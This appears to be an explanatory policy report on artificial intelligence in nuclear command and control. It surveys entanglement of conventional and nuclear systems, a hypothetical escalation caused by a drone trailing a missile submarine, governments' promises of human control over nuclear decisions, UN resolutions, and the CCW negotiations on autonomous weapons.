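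Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2022 that conventional and nuclear command could not be kept separate. "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that", he said, according to C4ISRNET. The main argument for integrating the two further is that a larger network offers more routes for a message. If one route fails, the message can take another, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This helps an authorised launch order reach the forces after an attack, which is the "always" half of the always/never problem.

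Conventional software that shares a network with nuclear systems still cannot launch a nuclear weapon, because crews need a valid coded order. But a fault or an intruder on the conventional side can reach information that nuclear commanders use. Sharing also gives an enemy a reason to attack the shared parts. Jamming a satellite to stop American drones, for example, might also cut a route for nuclear orders. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2026 that the Pentagon is replacing many elements of its nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3), so the degree of sharing is still partly a matter of choice.

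### Missiles and vehicles with two uses

Some missiles, such as China's DF-26 and Russia's Iskander, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Warning sensors cannot tell which one is on board, and better software would not help, because the data they collect does not contain that information. The launching government can supply it in a message. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and warned the United States shortly beforehand through a channel for reducing nuclear risks.

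Dual-capable missiles also complicate delegation for the side that attacks them. A commander might send autonomous drones to find and destroy mobile launchers that are bombarding an air base. The drones can recognise a launcher but cannot tell whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional, so the commander's tactical decision could destroy part of the enemy's nuclear force even if the drones follow their orders exactly.

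Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, think that fears about these weapons are exaggerated. They note that states have often used dual-capable weapons without starting a nuclear war, and they reject the idea that a leader whose nuclear weapons are under attack must use them or lose them. Russia's many conventional Iskander strikes on Ukraine fit their argument, although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to launch in reply. Their case against "use it or lose it" is weaker for a state that depends on a few mobile launchers than for one that has other weapons the enemy cannot find.

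Uncrewed vehicles can carry nuclear weapons too. Russia's Poseidon, formerly Status-6, is a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Geist and Lohn of RAND (2018) describe a plan to launch it from submarines in the Arctic, probably after an American first strike. It would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, evade anti-submarine defences by itself and explode at the American coast. It must navigate on its own because radio hardly works under water. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

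The drone's autonomy concerns navigation, so a person would still decide to use the weapon. But a voyage of 7,000 kilometres at that speed takes nearly three days. In that time the two sides might agree to a ceasefire, or Russia might discover that the attack it was avenging had been a false alarm. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled, but it lands within about half an hour, before much can change. A submarine crew could receive an order to turn back, or hesitate as the officers of the B-59 did in 1962. Unless Poseidon can also receive such an order, it would continue to its target even if the reasons for launching it no longer applied.

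### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement". *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) deals mainly with satellites, radars and communications that serve both kinds of force. An enemy might attack one of them to win a conventional battle and, as a side effect, damage the nuclear command system. Acton calls this an "incidental attack". Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues, writing from Russian and Chinese perspectives, also apply "entanglement" to the nuclear weapons themselves.

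New conventional weapons can turn a nuclear warning system into a battlefield target. The satellites that warn of a nuclear attack are probably also the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders. If the United States fired conventional gliders at Russia, Russia's satellites would help defend against them, so American commanders would have a reason to destroy the satellites. If they did, Russia would lose part of its nuclear warning system in the middle of a war.

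*Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes two ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. One is "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim mistakes the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. The other is the "damage-limitation window". A state may plan to limit the harm of a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch or shooting them down in flight. If it is losing the sensors it needs for this, it may feel it has to act while it still can.

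A human pilot can bomb the wrong radar, so none of this requires AI. But delegating decisions to machines also allows attacks that no senior person has considered. Lin gives the example of an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the AI adds to the nuclear risk even though it isn't connected to any nuclear system. According to Avin and Amadae, an attacker may not know that a system has a nuclear role. A machine with a list of targets would attack such a system because it was on the list.

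Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, but he does not name the target. India struck Nur Khan air base, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Indian officials denied hitting a nuclear site, and the conflict ended without nuclear use. The case shows that such attacks can happen between nuclear powers and need not lead to nuclear war.

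### A wargame with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, used to explore how autonomous weapons would affect a conventional conflict. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. A navy could warn an enemy by switching its drones from needing human approval to acting automatically, much as a government might send an aircraft carrier. Such a warning makes an accidental clash more likely when relations are worst.

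RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A captain who sees an enemy ship turn away may guess that its government is backing off. Software that tracks range and speed could recognize the gesture only if somebody had foreseen it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) also warns that leaders could find it harder to end a war if combat moved too fast for people to control.

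The game was exploratory and concerned conventional forces. It can show how unintended escalation might happen, but not how often it would happen or whether it would lead to nuclear use. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real commanders.

### A drone follows a submarine

A hypothetical case shows how lawful, limited decisions could add up to a nuclear crisis. Two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are fighting a conventional war at sea. B keeps most of its nuclear weapons on submarines. A uses autonomous underwater drones that can follow a submarine for days but are not allowed to fire.

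| When | Who acted | What happened | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before | A's engineers and procurement officials | They designed the drone to follow any submarine not on a friendly list, and to prefer the quietest | Which submarines it would meet |
| Day 1 | A's president | Ordered the navy to protect supply ships | How the drones choose what to follow |
| Day 1 | A's fleet commander | Sent twelve drones to search one area for ten days | That a missile submarine would cross it |
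| Day 4 | A drone | Detected a quiet submarine and followed it | That the submarine carried nuclear missiles |
| Day 5 | The submarine's captain | Reported that he could not shake off a pursuer | Whether it was armed, and what its orders were |
| Day 5 | B's naval staff | Told their leader that A was hunting B's nuclear force | That A's president had ordered only the protection of ships |
| Day 6 | B's leader | Sent mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases | The same |
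| Day 6 | A's president | Had to decide how to respond to B's nuclear preparations | That a drone had caused them |

The engineers had a sensible reason for their choice, because quiet attack submarines are the greatest danger to ships. But missile submarines are quiet too, since they survive by hiding. The fleet commander set limits on the target, the area and the time, and kept the decision to fire. By most definitions of meaningful human control, he controlled the drones. Yet nobody in A decided to threaten B's ability to retaliate. The president could have made that decision but did not know it had arisen.

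A human crew might have recognised the missile submarine by its sound and asked headquarters what to do, or might have followed it deliberately. American and Soviet submarines trailed each other's missile submarines during the Cold War, and no nuclear war resulted. Drones would create a new danger if they were cheap enough to follow several of B's submarines at once, because B's leader could then reasonably fear losing the whole force. Shanahan shares Lin's worry that AI could make submarines easier to find. But the scenario requires a drone to stay with a submarine whose captain is trying to escape, which is much harder than following a surface ship.

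### Keeping the systems apart

Separate networks would remove some of the overlap. A satellite that carried only nuclear orders would be of no use in a conventional battle, so an enemy fighting one would be less likely to attack it, deliberately or by accident. But dedicated satellites are expensive, and giving up the shared routes would leave fewer paths for an order. It would be cheaper to protect every shared system as carefully as a purely nuclear one, a measure that follows from Avin and Amadae's argument. Neither measure would have prevented the submarine crisis, because A's drones had no link to anyone's nuclear network.

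States could also bar autonomous attacks on nuclear forces. Silos and large warning radars are easy to exclude because they stay in one place, so a commander can put their coordinates on a list of sites that drones may not attack. Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to exclude because the weapon has to recognise them. As the scenario shows, the rule would have to cover following these forces as well as attacking them. A navy could keep its drones out of waters where missile submarines usually patrol, but the enemy's attack submarines might then shelter there. The distinction between missile and attack submarines will also become less useful, because the United States plans to put nuclear cruise missiles on its attack submarines in the 2030s.

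Agreements to limit military AI are also hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but Lin points out that nobody can tell what a computer does without seeing the code actually running on it, which a state could easily disguise. He concludes that states should not rely on such agreements. A government can still put the same limits in its own orders, and it has reason to do so even if its rival does not, because an unintended nuclear war would harm it too.

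Kimball proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. But software can only block an action it recognises as escalatory, and whether an action is escalatory depends on how another government will interpret it. A firebreak is more practical if it responds to something measurable. A's drones, for instance, could have had a rule to break off and report after twelve hours, or to stop when two of them were following submarines of the same type. An officer would then have looked at the case before B's leader did. An enemy who learned the rule could wait out the twelve hours, so the navy would lose some military advantage.

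Acton thinks unilateral measures are the most promising while relations are bad. The simplest is to make officers aware of the problem, so that they recognize that an attack on a satellite may have a conventional motive and consider how their own attacks will look. He suggests giving one senior official responsibility for this across the armed forces. In the scenario, that official could have asked before the war what a drone that prioritizes quiet submarines would find.

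### Limiting AI in warning systems

According to Lin, a use of AI in nuclear forces is less risky when mistakes matter little, people have time to review the output and can compare it with known facts, and the rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets all these conditions, but software that infers from troop movements whether an enemy intends to attack meets hardly any, because nobody can check the enemy's intention in time.

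Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would judge the whole system by its results, as regulators do with nuclear power stations. They suggest that states might keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year. Engineers would list the faults that could start an accident and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning software reports a non-existent attack once in ten years. The other sensors fail to correct it one time in a hundred, the operators miss the mistake one time in a hundred, and the leader then orders a launch one time in a hundred. The yearly risk is

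0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or exactly one in ten million. Now suppose that the operators have come to trust the software and miss the mistake half the time. The risk becomes fifty times as high, although a human is still in the loop and the machine has not changed.

Unlike a promise of human control, the calculation makes automation bias visible. Its weakness is that nobody can measure how often a leader would believe a false warning. Saltini and Pan accept that their method handles human and organisational failings poorly, and that states may find they cannot estimate the risk with confidence. They think finding this out would be useful, because it would show how little promises of human control guarantee.

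### Better warning and more time

AI might also make nuclear decisions safer. Shanahan accepts that it could improve early warning and track an adversary's forces more consistently, and Lin writes that it could help resolve conflicting signals faster. If software compared the satellite and radar data in one minute instead of four, an American president with seven minutes to deliberate would have ten. In the submarine scenario, better classification could have let A's fleet commander know on the fourth day that the drone was following a missile submarine. Errors would still happen without AI, as the Vincennes case suggests.

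Johnson argues that AI advice will be destabilising anyway, because it replaces the critical thinking, empathy and intuition that people bring to such decisions. That objection is stronger against software that recommends a response than against software that only compares radar tracks. A more practical worry is that the military could use the three minutes the software saves to bring forward the president's deadline, leaving the president no extra time to decide. Kimball expects AI to shorten deliberation, since armed forces want it so they can act faster than their enemies.

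A change of nuclear policy could provide far more time than software can. Kimball, like Blair, recommends moving away from prompt retaliation, and Acton agrees that this would make incidental attacks less dangerous. The change would work whether the mistake came from a shared satellite, an unidentified warhead or a biased analyst. In 2019, however, Acton thought China might be considering a move toward prompt retaliation, perhaps only during crises.

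Delaying a decision to launch nuclear weapons works only if enough of them would survive the wait. A state that uses AI to find its rival's submarines therefore reduces the time the rival's leader has to decide. The first state may then have to make its own decisions faster, because the rival is more likely to launch early.

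## What governments have promised about nuclear decisions

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that leading states declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made statements of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association. The exceptions are Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, whose 2022 law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. Some of the seven states' statements cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warnings and advice that would inform a leader's decision.

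### Which steps the promises cover

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to maintaining human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This covers steps before the decision, such as assessing a warning and briefing the leader, and steps after it, including sending the order and launching the missiles.

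How much this promise requires depends on the meaning of "critical", which has no agreed definition. Suppose software examines satellite images and reports that an enemy has moved its missiles out of their bases. One official might call that step critical because the president may act on the report, while another might disagree because an analyst reads it first.

The sentence that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on in November 2024 covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Software could assess the warning, recommend a response and transmit the order after the president approved it without breaking that promise. A leader who approved a strike based on a warning that nobody could check would also comply.

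| | Warning and advice | Decision to use | Carrying out the order | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, June 2022** | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Political leaders |
| **Britain, France and the US, August 2022** | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | The state; no office named |
| **Biden and Xi, November 2024** | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Any human |
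| **US law for fiscal year 2025** | Not mentioned | Assumed | Yes | The president |
| **China, November 2025** | Not mentioned | Humans have "ultimate responsibility" | Weapons stay under human control | Any human |
| **India, February 2026** | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | A human; no office named |
| **Russia, 2026** | Unclear | Human judgment is "decisive" | Unclear | Top leaders have oversight |
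| **US, May 2026** | Yes | Yes | Yes | The president |

In its report to the 2026 treaty review, Russia said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders, according to an unofficial machine translation. Humans could play a decisive role without deciding on each launch. The Soviet general staff would have made a decisive judgment by switching on Perimeter, even if the system had then sent the launch order with little further human action. Russia could therefore keep Perimeter without contradicting its statement.

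In a white paper on arms control, China calls for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. This statement does not mention nuclear weapons specifically. Requiring humans to take responsibility is weak by itself, since a government can be responsible for a launch that no person decided on.

Pakistan has told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it urges all nuclear-armed states to do the same. Neither Pakistan nor India says in these statements who must make the decision, although India's 2003 nuclear doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise retaliation. If Pakistan pre-delegated authority over its short-range Nasr missiles in a war, an officer at the front could decide to use them without breaking the promise, as long as he understood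 the situation well enough for his control to be meaningful.

Most of the promises use words such as "maintain", "retain" or "remain". These governments are promising to continue what they claim to do already, so they do not have to change anything about their forces.

### How the American wording has changed

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration told the treaty review in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out such decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as reaffirming the same policy.

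The 2026 sentence leaves out "all actions critical to". Read literally, the 2022 version requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy the 2026 version. The change may have been made only to shorten the sentence. Either way, the new administration kept the promise of a human in the loop, even though it wants to remove barriers to military AI.

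Between the two statements, Congress adopted the principle of "positive human actions", which protects steps such as missile crews turning launch keys. It does not cover the warning or advice the president receives. A law is harder to withdraw than an official's statement, but this provision sets out a policy without forbidding any particular system.

The phrase "in the loop" is also hard to apply to information. The Pentagon defined it in 2012 for weapons whose operator selects and authorises specific targets. It is much less clear what a person must do to be in the loop when software summarises satellite data. The head of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told a House committee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to analyse "vast data streams". In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*,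 Kimball (2026) quotes this testimony as one reason he thinks a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient. The testimony does not show that the United States has broken its promise, since analysts may review everything the software produces, but the promise does not specify how much review is enough.

### The political declaration and the military-AI summits

The State Department tried to get other countries to adopt the 2022 wording. In February 2023 it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines for states to endorse. The first version included the clause on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The current version, which the United States launched with other states that November, does not include it, as Kimball notes.

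The United States may have dropped the nuclear clause to attract more signatures, since most of the states it approached had no nuclear weapons, though this is a guess. The American promise of 2022 still stood, but states that endorsed the declaration no longer endorsed the nuclear principle with it.

South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul in September 2024, after the Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. The Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action" repeated the clause, describing human control and involvement in those same actions as "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. Pakistan thereby accepted wording that covers warning and advice, neither of which its statement to the United Nations mentions.

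Spain hosted a third summit in A Coruña in 2026. Kimball credits the meetings with important work, but in July 2026 he said they lacked American, Russian and Chinese support. He added that their agenda, which ranges from AI safety and innovation to autonomous weapons, is too broad for them to do much about nuclear command.

### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in NC3. Mexico had proposed it. The resolution appears in full in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) and has four operative paragraphs:

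- The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
- It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They should also explain how they put those policies into practice, voluntarily and without endangering national security.
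- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would develop in existing disarmament bodies.
- It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session.

The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". Its first paragraph is broader than most national promises because it covers the whole command system, not just the decision to launch. But it does not ban AI from that system or define "control" and "oversight".

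The preamble gives the reasons for the demand: AI could distort the information leaders act on and leave them less time to respond. It could also malfunction, be exploited by an intruder, or "hallucinate" (produce false information that looks plausible). The Assembly also quotes the Biden–Xi sentence and the British and French version of the 2022 promise, and urges other states to make similar declarations.

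None of the governments it quotes voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the result as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

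### Why states that accept the principle did not vote for it

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that France, Britain and the United States objected that the General Assembly resolution did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. China abstained for similar reasons.

Their description of the text is accurate. The Assembly mentions opportunities for AI only in support of nuclear disarmament, such as checking that states have destroyed their weapons. It does not mention that software might help an officer recognise a false alarm, but the four operative paragraphs would not prevent a state from using AI for that purpose under human control.

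Other states had the same concern but did not vote against the resolution. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate in the Assembly's disarmament committee, records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted for the resolution, though it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the danger of nuclear war. This concern therefore does not fully explain why three governments that had promised human control voted against a demand for it.

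Mennesson and Harjani suggest another motive. Even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how states should behave, and they think the nuclear powers wanted to guard against that. A government that makes its own promise can decide what the promise means and how much to disclose, whereas the resolution would give countries without nuclear weapons grounds to ask for a published policy and an account of how it works. This interpretation fits the votes, although no government gave this reason.

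Russia objected that it was premature for the General Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Those states know their own systems best and might speak more freely in private. But the Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had no active discussions on putting the principle into practice. If other states had to wait for such talks, the nuclear powers could postpone the subject indefinitely.

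India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. It abstained on the resolution because it thought that AI in nuclear command needed further study, that states did not share an understanding of the concepts involved, and that the text should not stigmatise a whole technology. Switzerland agreed in part, saying that the text did not address what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons. The objection is sound, but it also applies to India's promise, which does not define what counts as a human decision.

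According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside the nuclear command system, which would include conventional drones following missile submarines. It also pointed out that states differ in how they manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them. Disclosure could be dangerous for a country with a small nuclear force and a stronger neighbour, because describing its command system might help the neighbour disable it. The resolution partly addresses this by making the reports voluntary and allowing states to withhold information for security reasons.

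Some supporters thought the resolution too weak. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition to seek wider agreement, and that the nuclear powers had rejected it anyway. Egypt also disliked the word "possible" in the title because it considered the risks real. Zimbabwe stressed that its vote was not a licence for anyone to use nuclear weapons. Its remark reflects a worry that rules on the proper way to decide on a nuclear strike could make one seem more acceptable. The Assembly tried to prevent this by stating in the preamble that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament.

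### The wider resolution on military AI

At the same meeting, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so their reservations about 80/23 did not extend to every UN discussion of military AI.

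The American objection went further. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but in 2025, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" for AI. That objection would apply even to a resolution with a balanced account of the technology's benefits.

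Resolution 80/58 led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of this kind on military AI. The United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, including the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used earlier that year to help find targets in Iran. Many participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges, but Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. There was broad agreement only that further talks would be useful.

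### Meetings of the treaty members and campaigners in 2026

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. These conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, and this was the third in a row to end without agreed conclusions. El Universal's *México lamenta falta de acuerdos en Conferencia sobre armas nucleares* reports that the conference president, Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, did not submit the final draft for a decision because he saw no prospect of agreement. The reasons for the disagreement were not clear at the time. A paragraph on Iran was still in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

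Kimball blames the five nuclear powers for weakening the draft before it failed. He says they removed passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold urgent discussions. The last version called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control. Adopting that wording would not have obliged the five to discuss AI in their command systems. The American and Russian promises of 2026 come from reports that each government submitted to the conference, so neither promise depended on the conference's success. However, the other members did not adopt them as common commitments.

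In July 2026, Kimball argued at a Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, held at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, that national policies are not enough because governments can change them too easily. He called on nuclear-armed states to commit to human control through a binding agreement or coordinated action. He also proposed that warning software have no physical connection to launch authority, and that planners not use AI to choose nuclear targets, whether in advance or during a war.

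The second limit would go further than any national promise. The Biden–Xi sentence allows an algorithm to draw up a list of targets for a president to approve. The 2022 text requires human control of the list only if drawing it up counts as a critical action. Kimball would bar software from any part in drawing up the list. His proposal would prevent a president from choosing among options worked out only by a machine, but it would also rule out software that might find a military target farther from a city.

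### The United Nations in autumn 2026

Resolution 80/23 put the subject back on the General Assembly's agenda in autumn 2026. News India Times (2026) reports that on 19 October the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told the disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". He repeated that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and said India was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment. Such a commitment would address when a state may use nuclear weapons, a question that promises of human control leave open.

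Mexico was still promoting its initiative in November. La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) quotes the foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, as saying that humans must always take part in a decision to use weapons of mass destruction. His description was broader than the resolution, which covers only nuclear weapons. Taken literally, it would also require a human to take part in decisions to use chemical and biological weapons, even though using them is illegal no matter who decides.

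It is unclear from public reports whether the committee voted on a second resolution about AI in nuclear command. On 27 October it adopted a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The resolution refers to the failed treaty review and received 150 votes. Seven states, including China and Russia, opposed it, and the United States and France abstained.

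On 4 December 2026, at their first review conference, the parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned about AI in early warning, command and communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The treaty has 75 parties, and another 46 countries attended as observers. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, so the appeal did not add to what any of them had promised.

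### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It was the first time the three presidents had met together, and the meeting lasted about 80 minutes. They issued a joint declaration on peace, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published.

Diario Libre's *Declaración de Shenzhen* (2026) covers reform of the United Nations, energy supplies, the limits of international courts and nuclear risks. The presidents declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and that states must never fight one. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said the same in 1985, and the five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022. The presidents also agreed to open a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

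None of the four points, as Diario Libre reports them, mentions AI or human control of nuclear decisions. The declaration therefore did not extend the Biden–Xi sentence to Russia or confirm that the American president still supported it. Diario Correo's *APEC 2026* (2026) links to the newspaper's report that Xi had asked Trump in Shenzhen to cooperate in keeping AI under human control. That request was about AI in general and was not a joint nuclear commitment.

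The proposed dialogue could cover AI in nuclear command, since mistaken warnings and faulty software are nuclear risks. Discussing AI there would also answer Russia's complaint that the nuclear powers had not discussed the subject first, at least for the three largest. But Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026) reports that the declaration gives no dates and does not explain how the talks would work. The White House had lowered expectations of a nuclear agreement before the meeting.

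### What outsiders could check

Seven nuclear-armed states have published at least a sentence of policy, but resolution 80/23 also calls on them to explain how they put it into practice. A useful explanation would identify the steps that a state considers critical, what a person does at each one and what information that person has. None of the promises in the table is this specific.

The launch procedure is easier to inspect than the advice given to a leader. A state could show visitors a launch control centre where two officers turn keys, or demonstrate that no cable connects a warning computer to the launch equipment, but it could not prove that no other route to a launch existed. Such a route is difficult to find from outside. American intelligence watched a test of the Soviet Perimeter system without at first recognising it.

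Foreign observers would find it almost impossible to check the "informing" part of the 2022 promise. They cannot see who wrote a sentence in a president's briefing, and as Shanahan warns, the president may not know either. This makes the broadest promise, which covers more of the ways a leader could lose control of the decision, the hardest to verify.

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states regularly report their AI tools and precautions to a standing group of government experts. The group could not confirm that the reports were true, but it could compare them and ask why one state treated the combining of radar data as critical while another did not. States might also learn of precautions worth copying. The reports would need to leave out details that could help an enemy attack the command system.

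A promise can also matter within the government that made it. An engineer or officer who thinks a new system gives people too little control can cite the official policy when objecting to the system. Legislators with access to secret information can check more than foreign diplomats can. After Correll's testimony, for example, members of Congress could ask whether his software analyses attack warnings, and who reviews the results before they reach the president.

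## Negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments have mostly made their own separate promises about nuclear decisions, but they are trying to agree on common rules for autonomous weapons. Since 2014, the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been discussing how much of an attack a person must control. In November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years writing an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

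### Why the talks are separate from the nuclear ones

The CCW is a framework with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. These cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The CCW does not cover nuclear weapons, which states discuss under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in the General Assembly or directly with each other.

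This division leaves some of the overlapping systems without a forum. Russia's Poseidon drone steers itself across an ocean, but CCW rules would not cover it because it carries a nuclear warhead. Rules about attacks would also not apply to an unarmed drone that follows a missile submarine, even though the drone could set off a nuclear crisis.

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. That makes the convention attractive to governments wary of new rules. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the convention was the best possible platform and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

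### From informal meetings to a draft

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the first talks were informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another principle allows people and machines to interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. States could therefore endorse all eleven without agreeing on whether a person must be involved at the moment of attack.

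The convention's review conference in December 2021 ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty. According to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted the need for one, and the United States had pointed to benefits such as greater precision.

Two years later the parties compromised and told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let the experts draft the contents of a treaty without deciding whether there would be one. They met for 30 days over three years and worked from a "rolling text" that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

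Support for negotiating a treaty grew during 2026. According to the women's peace organisation WILPF, just over 40 states wanted to begin negotiations on the basis of the rolling text at the start of the GGE's March session, and more than 70 did by the end of that week. By September the number was 76. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 70 of these states were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

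### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The official date is 4 September because the chair had "stopped the clock" the evening before, which is a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline. The text isn't binding.

The document the group adopted contains the first description of a lethal autonomous weapon system that all the parties have accepted. According to the United Nations transcript of that evening, In den Bosch explained before the adoption how the members understood the description. It covers any system capable of selecting and attacking targets by itself, regardless of the purpose for which engineers designed it. On this reading, it would appear to cover the Altius drone even when an operator approves each target, although the Pentagon's definitions would treat that use as semi-autonomous.

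The description covers weapons that are given only a class of target, such as tanks, and select which ones to attack, but not weapons sent against a specific group of targets that the attack's planners chose, such as a particular formation. This partly settles the earlier case of the drone swarm and the tank formation. The swarm is outside the description when it takes off because the officer chose that formation. Once the tanks have scattered, however, the drones may in practice be searching for any tank in the area, and the chair did not explain when one situation becomes the other.

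### Control and human judgment

The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law that applies in armed conflict. Earlier drafts had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Several governments cared a great deal about the new word order, although the change looks trivial.

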